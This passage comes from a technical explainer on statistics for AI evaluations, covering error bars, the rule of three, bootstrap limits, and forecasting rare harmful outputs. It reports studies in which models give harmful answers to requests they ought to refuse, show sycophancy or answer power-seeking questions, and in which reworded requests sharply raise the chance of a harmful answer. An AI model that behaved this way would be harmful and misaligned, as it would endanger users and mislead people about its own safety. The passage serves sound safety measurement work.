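where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum counts each pair of related items twice, once in each order. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens. In the extreme case where all the scores in a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single item.

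Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

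With clusters of equal size m, a simpler formula shows roughly what to expect:

clustered standard error ≈ SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. A small language model answered 100 problems at a time. When the problems came from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one selection of problems to the next. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

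Evaluators can estimate ρ from earlier results and use it to widen the interval. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 from 15 of the original questions, and intervals widened by the formula had 93–98% coverage on templates from the other questions. The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With 10 templates, the corrected intervals had only 76% coverage, so a correction that works for a mean may not work for other summaries.

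### Comparing two systems

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a clear difference. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If both systems answered the same items, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each item and treats the differences as a single set of scores:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

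where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores. Systems usually find the same questions hard, so r is positive and pairing narrows the interval at no cost. In one of Miller's invented examples, two models differ by 2.5 points, each has a standard error of 0.7 points, and r is 0.5. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0. With pairing it is 0.7.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ:

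n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the item-by-item differences) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With plausible values, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 970 questions. On a test of 198 questions with one run each, the smallest gap an evaluator could reliably detect was 13.2 points. With ten runs per question, it fell to 7.5 points.

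D scored 0.92 in every conversation, so the differences between C and D vary exactly as much as C's scores do. C's mean is higher by 0.011 ± 0.008. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant, but an evaluator who chose C on that basis would be choosing the worse assistant.

### Small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that many AI tests are too small for this approximation. Tests of advanced abilities are expensive to write and often have only tens or hundreds of items.

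Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions each, scored right or wrong. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. It also gives impossible or absurd results for scores near 0% or 100%, as these intervals for a 20-question test show.

| Method | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
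|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.85 to 1.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.84 to 1 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

The standard formula estimates the standard deviation from the observed pass rate, which is why a perfect score leaves it with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval instead includes every true pass rate p that is compatible with the observed rate p̂:

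|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Bayesian interval assumes that all pass rates were equally likely before the test and covers the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two intervals, since the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true pass rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But with other distributions, the method's coverage generally stayed at least as good as the standard formula's. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every test size. The clustered standard error was too small on small tests.

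Both papers accept intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of items. But when failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of items. If a system fails once in 1,000 conversations, the standard formula gives an interval for the failure rate from −0.1% to 0.3%, while the exact interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. Bowyer and colleagues' warning therefore applies to a large safety test with few failures as much as to a small mathematics test.

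### Failure rates and the rule of three

The exact interval comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in n independent conversations. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number or more is 2.5%. The exact method is a sensible choice for safety limits, where an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

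C's 20 failures in 1,000 conversations give an interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. C therefore clearly breaks a 1% cap and meets a 5% cap, but we can't tell from this test whether it meets a 2.5% cap.

D had no failures, but this does not prove that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the probability of getting through n conversations without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this probability 5%:

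(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With 1,000 conversations, D's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three lost sets of records in every thousand. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is on the upper side. Software that calculates a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is 3.7/n.

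Similar rules hold for a few failures. The one-sided upper limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

The company in the earlier example tolerates lost records in 1 of 10,000 conversations. Under the rule, it would need to observe about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that D meets that limit.

The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If D's 1,000 conversations were ten variants of each of 100 scripts, and failure depended only on the script, the test would contain 100 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 3%, ten times as high.

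### Intervals for percentiles

An interval for a percentile can be read off the sorted scores without assuming a shape for the distribution. In a test with 1,000 items, each item has a 5% chance of scoring below the true 5th percentile, so the number of scores below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 6.9. In about 95% of tests, that number is within 1.96 × 6.9, or 13.5, of 50. The 95% interval for the true 5th percentile therefore runs roughly from the 36th lowest score to the 64th lowest.

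The general formula for the positions of the two limits is

n × p ± 1.96 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

with the results rounded outwards.

| Percentile | C's result | Positions of the limits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 3rd and 17th lowest | 0 to 0 |
| 2nd | 0 | 11th and 29th lowest | 0 to 0.95 |
| 5th | 0.95 | 36th and 64th lowest | 0.95 to 0.95 |

The interval for C's 5th percentile has zero width, although C's failures are serious. The interval for the 2nd percentile runs from complete failure to C's best score, because the true failure rate could be slightly above or below 2%. A percentile close to the failure rate is very unstable, so an evaluator who suspects a failure rate of about 2% should report the rate itself.

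A small test may not contain any results from the tail that the evaluator wants to describe. The chance that a single result is not in the worst 1% is 0.99, so the chance that none of n results is in the worst 1% is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

which means 299 items. This is the rule of three turned around, with f fixed at 1% and n unknown. For the worst 5%, 59 items are enough, and for the worst 0.1% the evaluator needs 2,995. In a test of 62 items, the chance of including even one result from the worst 1% is only 46%. With fewer than 299 items, an evaluator cannot give a lower limit for the 1st percentile at this level of confidence, other than the bottom of the scale.

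### The bootstrap and where it fails

The bootstrap is a general method for computing intervals for summaries that have no simple interval formula. The evaluator draws n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the summary for this set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

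To compare two systems, the evaluator should draw items rather than individual scores, so that both systems' results on each item stay together. This works even for the difference between two tail averages (the means of each system's worst results), which can't be calculated item by item because the two systems may fail on different items.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended a stratified bootstrap for their reinforcement learning benchmarks. It resamples runs separately within each task, so if a benchmark has five runs on each of 26 games, every resample also has five runs per game. Because the games stay the same across resamples, the interval covers variation between runs but not the choice of games, so in NIST's terms it applies to the benchmark and not to similar tasks.

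The researchers checked the method on 26 Atari games by running one program 200 times and drawing small samples from those runs. With 10 runs per game, the intervals for the median and the interquartile mean had close to the right coverage. With three runs, they were too narrow. The researchers also used the bootstrap to draw 95% bands around score-distribution curves. These bands are pointwise, so each has 95% coverage at a given score but a lower chance of containing the whole curve.

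An interval does not correct a biased estimate. The program SPR's median score across games differed by 0.03 on average between evaluations with 5 runs and evaluations with 100, while its actual advantage over a rival was only 0.08.

The bootstrap can't make up for having too few independent sources either. Qiu resampled whole templates or software projects instead of single items, the usual way to adapt the method to clusters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 projects, 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time when 40 tasks came from eight projects, 53% when they came from two, and 0% when they all came from one. With a single project, every resample contains only that project, so the method can't measure variation between projects.

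The bootstrap fails for the worst result, however large the test is. The chance that one draw misses the lowest observed score is (n − 1)/n, so all n draws miss it with probability ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, which is close to 37% for large n. In the other roughly 63% of cases, the resample's minimum is the observed minimum. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this argument to prove the failure for a maximum, and the same reasoning applies to a minimum. Very low percentiles have the same problem, since the 1st percentile of 100 scores is the lowest one.

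The new sets can also never contain a score below the lowest one observed. *The Functional Average Treatment Effect* (2023) points out that popular bootstrap intervals stay within the observed range, although the true extreme may lie outside it. For example, every set drawn from D's scores consists of 1,000 scores of 0.92, so the bootstrap interval for its minimum, its 1st percentile and its tail average is 0.92 to 0.92, even though the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

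One remedy, the m-out-of-n bootstrap, is to draw fewer scores than the test contains. *moonboot* (2024), which describes software for this method, lists the maximum among the cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails. If the evaluator draws 30 scores from 1,000, only 3% of the new sets contain the lowest one, so the results vary more realistically. The evaluator then has to convert the variation at 30 scores into the variation at 1,000, which requires knowing how fast the estimate improves as the test grows. This method would still always give 0.92 for D, because reusing observed scores cannot produce a failure that did not occur in the test.

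### Bounds on tail averages

A tail average has much wider uncertainty than a mean. C's average over the worst 5% is 0.57, and if C only ever scores 0 or 0.95, this average depends entirely on the failure rate:

tail average = 0.95 × (1 − failure rate / 0.05)

The limits of 1.2% and 3.1% correspond to a range of about 0.37 to 0.72, which is about 20 times as wide as the interval around C's mean from the same 1,000 conversations.

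Most systems have more than two possible scores, so the evaluator needs a method that works for any distribution, such as the one in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022). The paper states the method for losses, where higher is worse, but for scores from 0 to 1 it amounts to the following steps.

1. For every score, find the share of results below it.
2. Add a margin to these shares, so that with 95% confidence the true shares are no higher at any score.
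3. Construct the worst distribution that the raised shares allow, placing any unexplained results at the bottom of the scale.
4. Calculate the tail average of that distribution. The system's true tail average is at least this high, with 95% confidence.

D has never scored below 0.92, so by the rule of three, at most 0.3% of its conversations would. In the worst case, those all score 0. D's average over the worst 5% is then at least 0.92 × (1 − 0.003/0.05), or 0.86, and its average over the worst 1% is at least 0.64. These bounds depend on the lowest possible score. If a lost set of records counted as −1, the bound for the worst 1% would drop to about 0.35.

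The simplest margin is the same size at every score. For 1,000 items it is √(ln(20) / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, which has little effect in the middle of the distribution but a very large one in the tail. It lowers D's limit for the worst 5% from 0.86 to 0.21. For C it allows a failure rate of 5.9%, which is more than 5%, so C's limit is 0. *Quantile Risk Control* therefore uses the Berk–Jones statistic and adapts it to be most precise in the part of the distribution that the evaluator cares about.

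The margin covers the whole distribution, so the bounds hold simultaneously for the mean, every percentile and every tail share. An evaluator can therefore look at several tail shares without weakening the guarantee. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that this approach tends to overestimate the risk, and that later work obtained tighter bounds by estimating the risk measure directly and adding a correction. For a safety decision, a cautious bound is still preferable to a bootstrap interval that ignores unseen failures.

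### Many intervals at once

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one interval misses grows with the number reported. If an evaluator reports intervals for 20 separate groups of customers, the probability that all 20 contain their true values is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. With 20 groups, each gets a 99.75% interval, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02 and makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide. The chance that one or more of the 20 intervals misses its true value is then at most 5%.

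This is strict when there are many comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no higher than 0.05 × its position / m, and accepts the finding for that p-value and for all those before it.

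*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this method to its main tests, including the effects of modality and web search on accuracy. It labelled its other analyses exploratory and reported their p-values without correction. This is a reasonable compromise if researchers choose the main tests in advance.

Picking the best of many systems makes it look better than it is, just as picking the worst of many groups makes that group look worse than it is. Suppose 20 systems all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and each takes its own random test of 1,000 questions. The top system will typically score about 0.917, and in roughly 40% of such comparisons its 95% interval will lie entirely above 0.90. The remedy is again to retest on new questions.

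Floors are an exception. If a system must clear seven floors, each with the lower limit of its 95% interval, no correction is needed to guard against accepting an unsafe system, because such a system misses at least one floor and has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that floor by luck, however many others there are. Correcting for seven tests would only reject more systems that meet every floor.

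### What no interval includes

An uncertainty interval reflects only what varied in the test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sources of variation that evaluators often ignore, including differences in hardware, random events in an agent's environment and the evaluation procedure. An evaluator who uses one wording, one scaffold and one grader gets an interval only for scores from that combination, and those scores include any errors the grader makes.

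Agarwal and colleagues found that a difference in evaluation procedure could affect scores more than the difference between systems. Some researchers had reported a program's highest score during training instead of its final score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated an older program, DER, using the procedure applied to its supposedly better successor, CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result. An uncertainty interval around either score would not have revealed the effect of the procedure.

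The most serious error that an uncertainty interval leaves out usually comes from unrepresentative items. In Qiu's test on SWE-bench Verified, choosing projects at random with equal probability gave small projects too much influence, and the mean score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Selecting more tasks the same way would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

The same could happen with C. Suppose all 20 failures occurred in the 100 conversations where customers asked to merge two accounts. C then fails on 20% of such requests, which make up 10% of the test. If they make up 30% of the company's real conversations, the real failure rate is 6%, nearly twice the upper limit of 3.1%.

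An evaluator who knows how common each kind of request is in practice can correct the estimate by reweighting the results. Qiu removed most of the bias on SWE-bench Verified by reweighting tasks according to difficulty. But reweighting can't correct for kinds of requests that the test left out.

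## Estimating failures too rare for the test set to show

A test can miss a rare failure even if its items represent real use well. Evaluators can estimate how often such a failure happens by extrapolating from results that came close to failure, or by sampling in a way that makes failures more common and correcting for that afterwards.

### Small rates and large numbers

If a system fails with probability f on each use, independently of the others, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × f. The chance of at least one is

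1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n × f)

The table applies this to a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is only 63%, because some sets of a million uses have several failures and others have none. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) treats the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one as equal, which is a good approximation only when the expected number, n × f, is small.

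By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about three million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The most popular models receive that many queries within minutes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but users sending ten billion prompts would trigger it about a hundred times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in use.

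### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An assistant that fails on one in 10,000 requests might fail at random, whatever the request, or it might fail every time on one particular request that makes up one in 10,000 of the total. Repeating the requests in a test can reveal random failures, but it can't reveal a failure on a request that the test left out.

Most systems lie somewhere in between, because each query x has its own failure probability p(x), the chance that a single answer to it is a failure. The overall rate is the average of these:

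failure rate = mean over queries of p(x)

Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per query. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 requests that a model should refuse. First they collected one answer per request with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word. Then they collected 10,000 answers per request with random sampling, and an automatic grader marked each answer as harmful or not.

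| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with any harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share rose steadily with the number of samples, so the switch from greedy decoding to random sampling can't explain the whole increase. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

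The 74.0% includes every request that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it is not the chance that a user gets a harmful answer. It is also sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if no answer was harmful. False alarms on Olmo-3-7B's answers must be rarer than that, because only 17.9% of requests to that model had a flagged answer. If the false alarms were evenly spread, their rate could be at most about one in 50,000. But the rate may differ for models that write differently.

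### Forecasting from the highest failure probabilities

A failure probability gives an evaluator more information than a pass or a fail, because it shows how close a query came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast the results of large deployments from small tests. They call p(x) the elicitation probability. Their method has six steps.

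1. Estimate p for every test query, either from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or from the share of repeated answers that are harmful.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
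5. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The paper prints the formula in step 5 with a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line in step 4.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest of many values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, implies a straight line. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel with an analogy to the way language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the Gumbel worth trying but doesn't prove that it fits, so confidence in the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

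To see how the forecast grows, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. For simplicity, the line here passes through these two points instead of being fitted to ten.

| One query in | has a failure probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
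| 100,000 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by 3/4. Extending the straight line means assuming that every further tenfold increase does the same, which gives exponents of −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27 for the next three increases. A developer whose worst test query fails about once in 1,000 attempts should therefore expect the worst of a million queries to fail about once in 20.

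The chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer, if each gets one answer, is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the queries into small test sets and large sets that simulated deployment. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer. This probability takes little computation, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words.

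When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In the main set of results, which covered tests of various sizes, the share was 72%.

They compared the straight line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for the extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

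| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line did better on all three. It also underestimated the highest failure probability less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

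An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large ratios involve tiny probabilities, where forecasting one in a billion instead of one in a million for the worst query makes little practical difference. The average absolute difference in probability was below 0.02.

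Such forecasts are hard to score. The plain difference between the estimated and true probabilities barely separates one in a million from one in a billion, while an error measured in powers of ten becomes infinite if the method estimates zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes an error measure for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

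In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. However, a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

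The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people find new uses for it. They checked forecasts for deployment sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many.

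### When the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment set of 2,050 others. They chose that example to show a large error, but its deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

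They name two conditions for an accurate forecast: the line has to stay straight up to the scale of deployment, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will score highest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that nearly always makes an assistant fail. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line would describe only the other requests. A million requests would include about 100 of that kind.

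Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out how each source of error affects the forecast. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. A missing kind of query makes it too low, and a better formula can't fix this if common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

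They propose changing the model instead of the formula, by training it until its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, with training designed to change the model as little as possible, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3. The method looks promising, but the largest gains came from tasks the researchers built so that the ordinary forecast would usually fail.

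### The fragility of tail-shape estimates

Jones and colleagues assume a shape for the tail. An evaluator could instead estimate it from the data, using a standard formula for results above a high threshold u:

share of those results that exceed u by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), whose logarithm is a straight line. A positive ξ means that extreme results are more common than the straight line implies, and a negative ξ means that there is an upper limit.

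Small errors in ξ cause large errors in extrapolation. One in 1,000 of the results above the threshold exceeds it by more than 6.9σ if ξ is 0, compared with 21σ if ξ is 0.28.

Zhou found that an apparent difference of 0.28 in ξ was mostly noise. The experiment measured the toxicity of text generated by Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random disturbances to the model's input. With 2,000 prompts in each condition, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

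The smaller experiment had only 100 results above the threshold in each condition. The standard error of a difference between two tail indices is roughly

(1 + ξ) × √(2 / number of results above the threshold)

or about 0.26 in this case, so the difference of 0.28 was hardly larger than one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 when ξ is near 0, an evaluator needs at least 1,570 results above the threshold for each system. If the threshold marks off the worst 5%, that takes about 31,400 prompts.

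Zhou proposes five checks before anyone claims that two systems differ in tail shape.

- Their mean scores are practically equal, so the confidence interval for the difference lies within a tolerance set in advance.
- Their tail averages, here over the worst 10%, are practically equal in the same sense.
- Each system has enough results above the threshold.
- The formula fits the results above the threshold.
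- The estimate of ξ stays about the same when the threshold moves slightly.

If a pair passes all five, the confidence intervals for ξ must also not overlap, and the difference must exceed 0.10.

The check of fit showed a distortion caused by the scoring scale. The toxicity classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and clearly toxic texts cluster just below 1 even when some are much worse than others. For Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the worst 1% were above 0.9. The estimate of ξ for this model was 1.21 with a threshold at the worst 5%, which suggests a very heavy tail, and −1.01 with a threshold at the worst 1%, which suggests a hard upper limit.

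Zhou solves this by converting each score s to its logit, log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper limit. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. On the logit scale, the formula fitted all four models at the worst 1%. The estimates of ξ lay between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tails had come from the original score scale.

Zhou found another false result by moving the threshold. With the threshold at the worst 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and passed every check except stability. No pair of models met the requirements at the four other thresholds Zhou tried.

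This is strong evidence that tail shape is easy to misjudge, but weak evidence that models have the same tail shape. Only one of the six pairs had means and tail averages similar enough to be worth comparing, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the required 0.10. The rule would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou has also shown only on simulated data, not on actual model outputs, that the checks let a real difference through.

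For most evaluations, a tail average and a failure rate are safer to report than a tail index. Straight-line forecasts avoid the noise of estimating ξ, but they have to assume its value.

### Importance sampling

Forecasting also requires good estimates of individual failure probabilities, and estimating them by repetition takes many samples. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 answers will contain no harmful ones.

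Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, one that gives harmful answers more often, and corrects for this by reweighting them:

estimate of p(x) = (1/k) × sum of (h × P(answer) / Q(answer)) over k answers

where h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, P is the answer's probability under the model being tested, and Q is its probability under the sampling model. An answer that the sampling model gives 1,000 times as often counts for only a thousandth.

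Suppose the tested model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts and the sampling model gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 answers from the sampling model contains about 50 harmful ones, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the tested model's true rate.

The weights are never this uniform in practice. The estimate is right on average as long as the sampling model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. But if the sampling model rarely produces some of those answers, most samples will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

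Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling with 10,000 answers per query. Importance sampling matched those results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts, with the largest advantage for the rarer behaviour.

The comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. The researchers left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, and a single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. Some of their published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling.

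The estimates also showed that a tiny failure probability for one wording of a request doesn't guarantee a similarly low probability for other wordings. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in a thousand with the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such increases somewhat, but sampling directly from the worst rewrites did produce harmful answers sooner.

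Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewrites at random, so most requests probably had rewrites in both groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests than for new kinds of request. The experiments also covered only single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and the method requires access to the tested model's weights.

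### Reaching a rare event in stages

Outside evaluators rarely have access to the weights of commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced a method called RARETRAP that needs only prompts and answers. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

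They applied it to answers that waste computing power by running far too long or repeating themselves. For length, they counted an answer as severe if it had at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the answers to the initial 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. RARETRAP then sampled more prompts whose answers reached that length, keeping their relative probabilities the same. The longest tenth of these answers had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth at the next stage had at least 8,118. At the last stage, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. RARETRAP used 3,700 evaluations to produce this estimate. Direct sampling would have found only about one such answer in the same number of evaluations.

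The estimate for GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%. The two figures are not a fair comparison of the models, partly because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

The probabilities also depend on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP generates artificial prompts using a second language model, called the surrogate. With the same surrogate, estimates for over-long answers among the ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But the estimate for another Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when the researchers changed the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues state that the results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The estimates can show which model does worse under the same conditions, but a company can't multiply them by its number of users to predict how many will see the problem.

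In four comparisons, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. They also warn that tied results, such as several answers of the same length, can bias the estimate.

### Grader errors at low rates

A computer can count tokens without error, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Then

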